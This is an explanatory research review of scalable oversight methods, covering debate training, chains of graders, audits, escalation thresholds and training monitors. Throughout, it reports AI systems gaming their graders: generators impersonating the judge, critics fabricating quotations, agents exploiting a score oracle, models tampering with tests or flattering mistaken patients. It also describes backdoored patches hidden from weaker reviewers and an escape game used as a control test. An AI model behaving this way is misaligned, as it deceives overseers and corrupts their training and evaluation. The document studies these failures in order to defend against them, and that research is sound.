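Most experiments on debate have used models that weren't trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to win debates on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training against a language-model judge.) The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

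The generator writes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model given different instructions, then writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, without seeing a reference answer. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. If the generator gets six of the eight votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

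The critic gets more reward when a solution is rejected, whether or not the solution is correct. In one set of instructions, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this, and the critic went from often conceding that a solution was correct to rarely doing so.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model against the judge alone and, separately, against the true answers. The table shows the highest accuracy each version reached on new problems.

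| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This figure is imprecise because the gap is small and only one run used the true answers. At the lower end of that run's 95% interval (75.9%), debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The other two figures pool three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic.

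After the peak, accuracy with the judge alone fell while the reward kept rising, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without true answers would probably train past the peak, so the two-point difference between the peaks understates the critic's benefit.

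The generator trained against the judge alone learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its responses once training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. In the debate runs, the generator didn't develop these tricks. The critic mostly pointed out steps the generator had skipped or quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real.

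Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to score well with the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the model rewarded by the judge did only slightly worse. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This fits the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, in which training amplified an error that the checker always accepted.

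### Critics can fool the judge too

Debate worked in these experiments only because the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that went over. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the generator's accuracy held up. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

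In a smaller experiment by another team at about the same time, the judge got worse during debate training. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, several times the DeepMind team's limit. The critic learned to condemn correct solutions in strong but general terms, and the judge rejected more and more of them. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, when the generator could no longer reply.

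The generator's accuracy still rose, and in the one run with the weak judge it rose further than without a critic. This may be because training compares solutions to the same problem. A critic that lowers every solution's score by the same amount doesn't change which ones score best, so spurious critiques do the most damage when they lower the scores of correct solutions more than those of incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome partly to the problems, most of which the Qwen3 model could already solve and mark before training.

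They also weakened their own judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator fooled this judge sooner than the standard one, as both of Wang's explanations of judge hacking would predict. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the weakened judge's accuracy, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critic. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, whose accuracy was already holding up.

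However, the critic facing the weakened judge bluffed and made up quotations, and the generator responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Debate can apparently improve the solutions without making the debaters honest, which matters if a developer wants to use the critic for anything else.

Two further experiments tested what the debaters could be taught. In one, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training restored its accuracy to about the usual peak, though overriding an instruction is an easier test than overriding a goal the model has learned. In the other, they froze the generator and rewarded the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so the judge's verdicts missed some of what the critic knew.

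### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how a judge uses a critique, without training the debaters. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic that could agree or disagree responded, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

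They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The table shows how many points judges gained from hearing a critic as well as the proposer. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
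|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critique instead of testing it. Every debater, including the critics in those two pairings, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so a generation-verification gap in the stronger model isn't enough for a pairing to succeed. A simpler judge prompt reduced the gain in the first result from 14.0 points to 7.3, so part of that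 gain depends on the judge's instructions.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution reinforces it. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring both conditions before using debate, although with only five pairings they can't separate these conditions from general differences in ability.

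Elasky's judges gained nothing from rounds of argument after the first critique. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got more varied results in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, for a total of more than 52,000 pieces of text per problem. It could then imitate training one side at a time, without actually training the debaters, by selecting the solutions, critiques or replies that did best with the judge.

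When the judge alone selected solutions, accuracy fell on programming problems, as in the earlier best-of-n examples. Adding a critique corrected this. Replies raised accuracy further on programming problems and ARC puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Arcadia's judges, like the DeepMind team's weakened judge, gave verdicts without reasoning first, which may be why replies helped them more than they helped Elasky's.

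Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic. But best-of-10 selection moves a generator only slightly, by a KL divergence of 1.4 according to Gao's formula. A fixed critic may be enough until the generator learns to write mistakes that the critic overlooks. Arcadia used only 28 problems in its main analysis and says that its method could miss small effects.

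### People as judges

The original proposal had a human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological topics. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

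Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. When a single model argued for one of the two statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within what chance would produce. When the final question was about a related statement that the debaters hadn't discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance.

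Models gained less consistently. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%. Groups of people using a weighted vote improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges gave a significant improvement, even with more judges. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, minorities with the right answer switched more often than minorities with the wrong answer. The reverse was true in groups of different models.

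People are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and better arguments may not fix this. A person who knows a model is usually right starts out inclined to believe it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied 192 people who answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-4. The participants knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it.

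Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. An overall gain is hard to achieve because rejecting right answers can cancel out the benefit of correcting wrong ones. Someone who always agrees with the model gets 75 out of 100 questions right. If the arguments lead that person to correct 8 of the 25 wrong answers but also to reject 8 of the 75 right ones, the total doesn't change. A gain is even harder with a more accurate model, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake.

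In a second experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they could and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people can answer questions that the model can't.

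A difference in what the judges saw helps reconcile these results with Carro's. Recchia's participants saw which answer the model itself had given, but Carro's saw two equal opponents. A developer who uses human judges should therefore hide which answer is the model's own where possible. This is difficult when the judges are asked whether a particular piece of the model's work is any good.

### Chains of graders

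A developer could also bridge a large gap between grader and generator in small steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) works out when this should succeed.

They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, then

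P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in 11, or 9%.

A model's skill at a particular game depends on its general ability, g. Below some threshold g₁, the model can't play properly and its rating is flat. Between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows and the rating is flat again:

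E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

The slope α is how much an extra point of general ability adds to skill at the game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. They had models play four games against one another and used the results to estimate how often oversight with the best number of steps would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability.

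| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but guessing would win half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other three games. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in debate, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them, at least on the questions in the main test. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than reviewers did, mostly because more capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden.

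Every step in a chain must succeed, so adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose that one extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. Let D be the total gap in general ability and a the overseer's lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. With n equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is D/n − a, so

P(all n steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

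For a total gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer has a 400-point lead at equal ability | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| No lead at equal ability | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

Small steps help if the game favours the overseer, because they can then make the overseer likely to win each one. If the game favours neither side, the opponent is ahead at every step, however small, and the best plan is a single attempt. Even with the 400-point lead, the best chain fails two times in three. A chain of graders therefore doesn't remove the need for a task on which checking is easier than deceiving.

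The formula also assumes each step is independent. In a real chain, a flaw that the first overseer misses could pass to the next model, which would be a poor judge of the same flaw in its successor. Engels and colleagues also assume that the straight lines continue beyond the models they tested. The opponents in their games were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. The percentages are useful for comparing games and plans, but they don't predict how often real oversight would fail.

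### Learning more than the grader knows

A model trained on a weak grader's verdicts can sometimes become more accurate than the grader. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) had a small model label examples, then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the stronger model on the true labels, and measured how much of its advantage over the small model remained when it learned from the small model's labels instead.

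A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in its initial training. Mostly correct labels may be enough to teach it what the task is, and it can then apply what it learned earlier. But it may instead learn to imitate the supervisor's mistakes.

When a GPT-2-level supervisor trained a GPT-4 student, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language-classification tasks. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered about a quarter, and a method that strengthened the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and over 40% with supervisors closer to its own size. Passing the labels through successively larger models improved the chess results, which is some direct evidence for keeping each step in model size small.

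Results were worst on the task closest to this report's subject, in which the student had to learn which chatbot responses people prefer, as a reward model does. It recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%. Burns and colleagues didn't train a generator against the resulting reward models, which would have rewarded it for exploiting any mistakes the student had copied.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on a similar preference task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

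Unlike a developer facing this problem, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score computed from the true labels. They exploited this score in ways the researchers hadn't expected, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. One of the two methods the researchers carried over to mathematics and programming worked on both, and the other failed on programming. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The 97% result shows how much of the student's ability weak labels can bring out when someone can measure success, but it doesn't show that a developer could find the right method without true labels.

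### From easy tasks to hard ones

A developer can train a model on good labels for easy tasks, rather than bad labels for hard ones, and hope that it learns something general. Early results on this *easy-to-hard generalisation* looked promising. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, cite a 2024 study in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Another 2024 study found that reward models could generalise from easy problems to hard ones even when generators didn't.

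Kordi and colleagues suspected that such studies relied too much on people's opinions of what is hard. They estimated difficulty from the published results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β,

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

The researchers sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and helped less as the gap grew. Sometimes training on easy questions made a model worse at hard ones than it was without extra training. The difficulty scores were also only weakly related to school grade or experts' ratings, so a developer who chooses training tasks by how hard people find them may misjudge how hard they are for the model.

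The study trained models to produce answers and sorted questions by how hard they were to solve. Its results may not show whether a skill carries over from work that is easy to mark to work that is hard to mark, which is what matters for a weak grader.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to tell true statements from false ones, either by training a probe on very easy labelled examples (such as which of two numbers is larger) or by using methods that need no labels. These methods had done well on standard tests, so the researchers added difficulties that a developer would probably meet in practice.

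In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. In another, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and most methods instead sorted them by political leaning. Other tests used training examples that were nearly all correct, or mixed mathematics with questions of political value that have no correct answer. None of the methods worked reliably. Combining easy labels with unlabelled examples of the hard task helped only partly. Without labels for the hard task, a developer might not notice that the probe had learned to detect agreement or political leaning.

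How quickly a model's reward rises during training may give some warning that weak supervision is failing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports on training with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards the model gave itself. Models whose training reward rose slowly improved on new problems as it rose, while those that reached a high reward quickly had mostly memorised the examples. The best predictor, before training, of which would happen was whether a model's written reasoning actually supported its answers. But the tests had answers the researchers could check, and a slowly rising reward could also come from a generator slowly learning to fool its judge.

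Some developers hope that training on more checkable tasks will eventually improve performance on uncheckable ones. Models have become better at writing while developers trained them heavily on mathematics and code, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this is weak evidence. A simpler explanation is that developers also trained models on feedback about ordinary writing, which people can judge fairly well. Such feedback is unreliable for research whose quality people can't judge. Showing that the skill has carried over to this research would also require a grader that can recognise good research.

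## Detecting unreliable grades and passing them on

Researchers could measure how well these methods worked because they had the right answers. A developer training a model on new, hard work mostly doesn't have them, but can usually pay an expert to judge a small sample. Other ways of spotting unreliable grades cost less but miss more of them. Once a developer knows which grades are doubtful, a stronger grader or a person can grade those cases instead.

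### Auditing a sample

An *audit sample* is a random selection of graded outputs for which the developer gets the correct verdict from an independent source. Suppose the developer audits the grader twice, to see whether its error rate has risen from p₁ to p₂. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, each audit needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

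answers. Telling a 20% error rate from 25% takes about 1,090 answers each time. At ten minutes per answer, that is 180 hours of an expert's work per audit. A rise to 30% takes only about 290 answers to detect, but a rise to 21% takes about 25,600, so audits mostly catch large failures.

The false-accept rate takes more work to measure because only wrong answers count towards it. If the generator is right 80% of the time, the developer has to check about 5,450 answers to find 1,090 wrong ones.

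When correct answers are known, a program can generate test cases for the grader. The method in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a known answer without changing its meaning, for example 0.5 as 1/2, so a grader that rejects the new version must be wrong. It also alters known answers so that their meaning changes, and a grader that accepts the altered versions must be wrong too. This produced 307,420 verdicts on four graders without anyone judging an answer. Such tests find faults in how a grader compares answers with a key, but they don't show how it handles the generator's own mistakes.

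### Keeping the sample up to date

An audit of a grader soon goes out of date if the generator is improving, because graders tend to accept a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger generators. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o mini marked grade-school mathematics without an answer key. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion.

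Rajput and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections. Whenever the grader rejected an answer, a stronger model's answer replaced it and became a training example. In every round, the grader's estimate was that about 3% of the answers users received were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. Training was making the model worse, but the estimate barely changed because the grader counted every mistake it missed as a correct answer. This was a single training run, though they argue that the gap is much too large for variation between runs to explain.

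A sample containing only the latest outputs can be misleading in another way, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it has both the right format and the right number, and one grader checks just the format. Let q be the share of failed answers that have the right format. Measured against overall success, a perfect format checker has

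AUC = 1 − q/2

because it ranks every badly formatted failure below a success but can only tie on the other failures. As the generator learns the format, q rises towards 1 and the AUC falls towards 0.5. In their experiment with grade-school mathematics, the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 42% to 98%, and a perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52.

A developer might respond by retraining the checker on recent outputs, but these contain almost no badly formatted answers to learn from. In an experiment with heart recordings, this kind of retraining made a grader worse at catching failures, including those of a generator it had never seen. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each component on its own kind of failure and keeping examples of those failures in the retraining data. An audit set should therefore combine fresh outputs, which show the current error rate, with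 older failures the generator no longer produces.

### Warning signs that need few or no known answers

If two graders disagree about whether an answer is right, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel of k is worth is roughly

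k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and adding any number of similar judges would never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

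Choosing more varied judges helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

A developer with only one grader can have it mark the same answer several times. If the grader accepts an answer half the time, five verdicts will fail to be unanimous 94% of the time. But repeated marking can't reveal a mistake that the grader always misses. Training favours such mistakes, because they receive more reward than ones the grader accepts only half the time.

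A third sign is a score that rises faster than audited quality, as when the solver in ungated self-play came to agree with itself almost completely while getting almost everything wrong. Detecting this requires some audits, but the developer only has to compare two trends. If the grader was already too generous before training, the gap between score and audited quality may not change. Quality can also fall while the score stays flat, as it did in Rajput's experiment. If the auditor is a model that misses the same errors as the grader, audited quality will appear to rise along with the score.

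### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger grader

A grader that is fast and inexpensive to run can mark the cases that resemble its training data and pass the rest to a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 labelled pairs to choose the better of two responses, and used DeepSeek-R1 as the stronger judge.

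A reward model can be unsure because the two responses are about equally good, in which case a stronger judge may not help much. It can also be unsure because the pair is unlike anything in its training data. Xu and colleagues measure only the second kind of uncertainty:

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers that the network computes from the pair, Σ is a matrix calculated from the training data, and λ is a scaling constant. The value of u is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and grows as pairs differ more from that data. Any pair with u above a threshold goes to DeepSeek-R1.

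The table shows the percentage of correct choices on RM-Bench, a test in which the worse response often has a more attractive style.

| Share of pairs passed on | 0% | 2% | 11% | 27% | 44% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least familiar pairs | 68.0 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Pairs chosen at random | 68.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 77.1 | 88.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a better judge more often. Passing on a random 44% of pairs gains 9 points, and choosing the least familiar pairs instead gains another 5.

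The benefit was smaller when the combined grader was used to train a generator. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the generator's win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Passing on the least familiar 18% of pairs raised the win rate to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs were passed on.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

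Xu's threshold doesn't promise any particular error rate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had already shown how to choose one that does. The user sets a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerated chance that the method fails, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold λ satisfies

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

To set the threshold λ, they collect a few hundred comparisons with human verdicts. They start with a very strict threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it, and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They then relax the threshold step by step and stop before the upper limit passes α. Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 comparisons lie above the threshold. The threshold passes if the judge disagrees with people on 14 of them, or 7%, because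 a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would do that well only 9% of the time, which is below δ. With 15 disagreements, the threshold fails.

The judge grades each comparison up to five times, each time after seeing examples of different preferences. Its confidence is the average probability it gives the winning response. For GPT-4 on one test, this measure had an AUC of 0.72 for predicting whether people would agree with the verdict, compared with 0.64 for the probability from a single grading.

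Jung and colleagues used two cheap models first and passed uncertain cases to GPT-4. On conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, their method graded 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, just above the 90% that δ = 10% requires. A threshold set for GPT-4 from the raw disagreement rate, without the upper limit, met the target only 54% of the time.

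The remaining 37% of comparisons got no verdict. People also agreed less about those, so many may have had no clear answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second evaluation method before leaving a case ungraded, which reduces the number of ungraded cases. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every test.

### When training shifts the data

These guarantees assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. Jung's threshold still worked when the calibration and test responses came from different chatbots, but none of those chatbots had been trained to score well with the judge. Such training favours answers that the judge confidently overrates, so the error rate above a fixed threshold can rise. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which similar guarantees failed on a new dataset unless researchers verified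 them again. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds that a guarantee can be too optimistic when a model attempts the same task several times. GRPO samples several answers to each question, and 16 answers to one question give a developer less information than answers to 16 different questions.

A threshold that moves in response to errors can cope with changing data. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use one to restrain an AI agent. The agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback, and gives each a usefulness score U. Weaker models score the actions too, and Δ is the total difference between their scores for an action and for the fallback. The system carries out the action with the highest

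U − λΔ

so a larger λ makes it more cautious. After each step, it learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and updates

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel one harmful one, which is exactly a 5% rate.

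The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, λ has changed by η(total loss − αT). Above some value λ̄ the system always chooses the fallback, which does no harm, so λ can't rise beyond λ̄ + η. If λ started at λ₀, this means that

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

The last term shrinks to zero as T grows. The guarantee is *conformal*, meaning it doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution, and here it holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

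In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. The researchers had it hide a vulnerability in about half of the most thorough patches, and ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed all three. The system stayed within both targets tested, choosing a patch with a vulnerability 5.0% of the time when the target was 5% and 17.0% of the time when it was 20%. But at the 5% target it lost most of the advantage of the stronger patches, solving 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the quickest patch and 29.0% for always choosing the most thorough one.

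To apply this to grading, a developer could treat a wrong accepted verdict as the harmful action and a human verdict as the fallback. A shift in the data wouldn't break the bound. But the system needs the true loss after each step, which a developer without ground truth doesn't have. Delays and random errors in the loss do little damage, but a second judge that misses the same mistakes would report no loss, so λ would keep falling. Training could also weaken the bound by teaching the generator to make harmful outputs look almost the same as the fallback. This makes Δ smaller and λ̄ larger, so the bound takes longer to become useful. If Δ reaches zero, no value of λ is enough. Because the guarantee covers a long-run average, it also offers little protection against a rare but very serious mistake.

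### Confident mistakes are never passed on

A stronger grader can correct the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make them too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They compared it with three language-model judges on nine sets of work that people had marked. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, passing Jev's uncertain cases to these judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The main benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev. Some of the shared errors may come from conventions that the human markers followed but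 the rubrics didn't state.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to confident mistakes during training. They trained two open models to refuse harmful requests, using Jev's probability that a response was harmless as the reward. In a test with human labels, Jev had confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11%. A stricter threshold reduced this to 1.9%, but then 63% of all responses would have gone to the stronger judge.

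They tracked both the number of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed and the share of all harmful responses that these made up. Suppose harmful responses fall from 100 to 20 per thousand, and the ones Jev confidently passes fall from 15 to 6. The share doubles from 15% to 30%, even though there is less undetected harm. This is roughly what happened. According to a separate safety model, undetected harm fell in all 11 runs, and clearly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts.

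When Lee and colleagues rounded the probability to 0 or 1, undetected harm rose instead, by 1.5 and 1.7 points in two runs. The resulting models still did better than the original on a standard safety benchmark, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would have missed the problem. The measured change in harm also depended on the reference model used. With a different safety judge as the reward, undetected harm did not increase according to one reference model, but doubled in one run according to another.

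Jev confidently passed ten responses that human annotators had flagged as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. However, the two annotators did not agree that any of the ten was harmful, so these were borderline cases and are weak evidence about whether strong judges would miss obvious harm. An audit should still include a random sample of the confident verdicts, because human review of only the doubtful ones will never find these mistakes.

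### Predicting which mistakes training will exploit

Wang's measurements before training gave a rough idea of how badly training would fool a judge, though not of which mistakes it would exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* predicts the first loophole from its *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × how often the generator produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded only about 1.2 times per step. The model should learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

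The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against seven judges that had the answer key. They studied 14 known kinds of empty answer, which make no real attempt at the problem. The model wrote these only 19 times in about 175,000 responses on its own, so the researchers first trained it on examples that included them at various rates. The model learned to exploit empty answers in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. It did not exploit any kind with an exposure below 1.9.

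Fixing one loophole at a time gained little, because when a rule blocked the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the generator began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. The prediction also covers only the first loophole, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often became dominant later. A bigger limitation is that exposure can be calculated only for patterns somebody has already listed. A developer could measure how often a generator writes empty answers, but nobody has listed the ordinary mathematical mistakes that fooled Wang's judges.

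### Monitors during training

A developer can also add a *monitor*, a second grader that checks for signs of cheating rather than marking the work, and penalise the responses it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and running every experiment ten times. The model could cheat by tampering with the tests on programming problems, agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, or inventing facts in biographies.

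On the programming problems, the researchers used either a large language model judge or a probe that read the generator's activations as the monitor. Most runs still ended in cheating. The researchers also simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict 90% or 70% of the time and erred at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. The generator can't learn to exploit random errors, but a real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistake, which the generator can learn to exploit.

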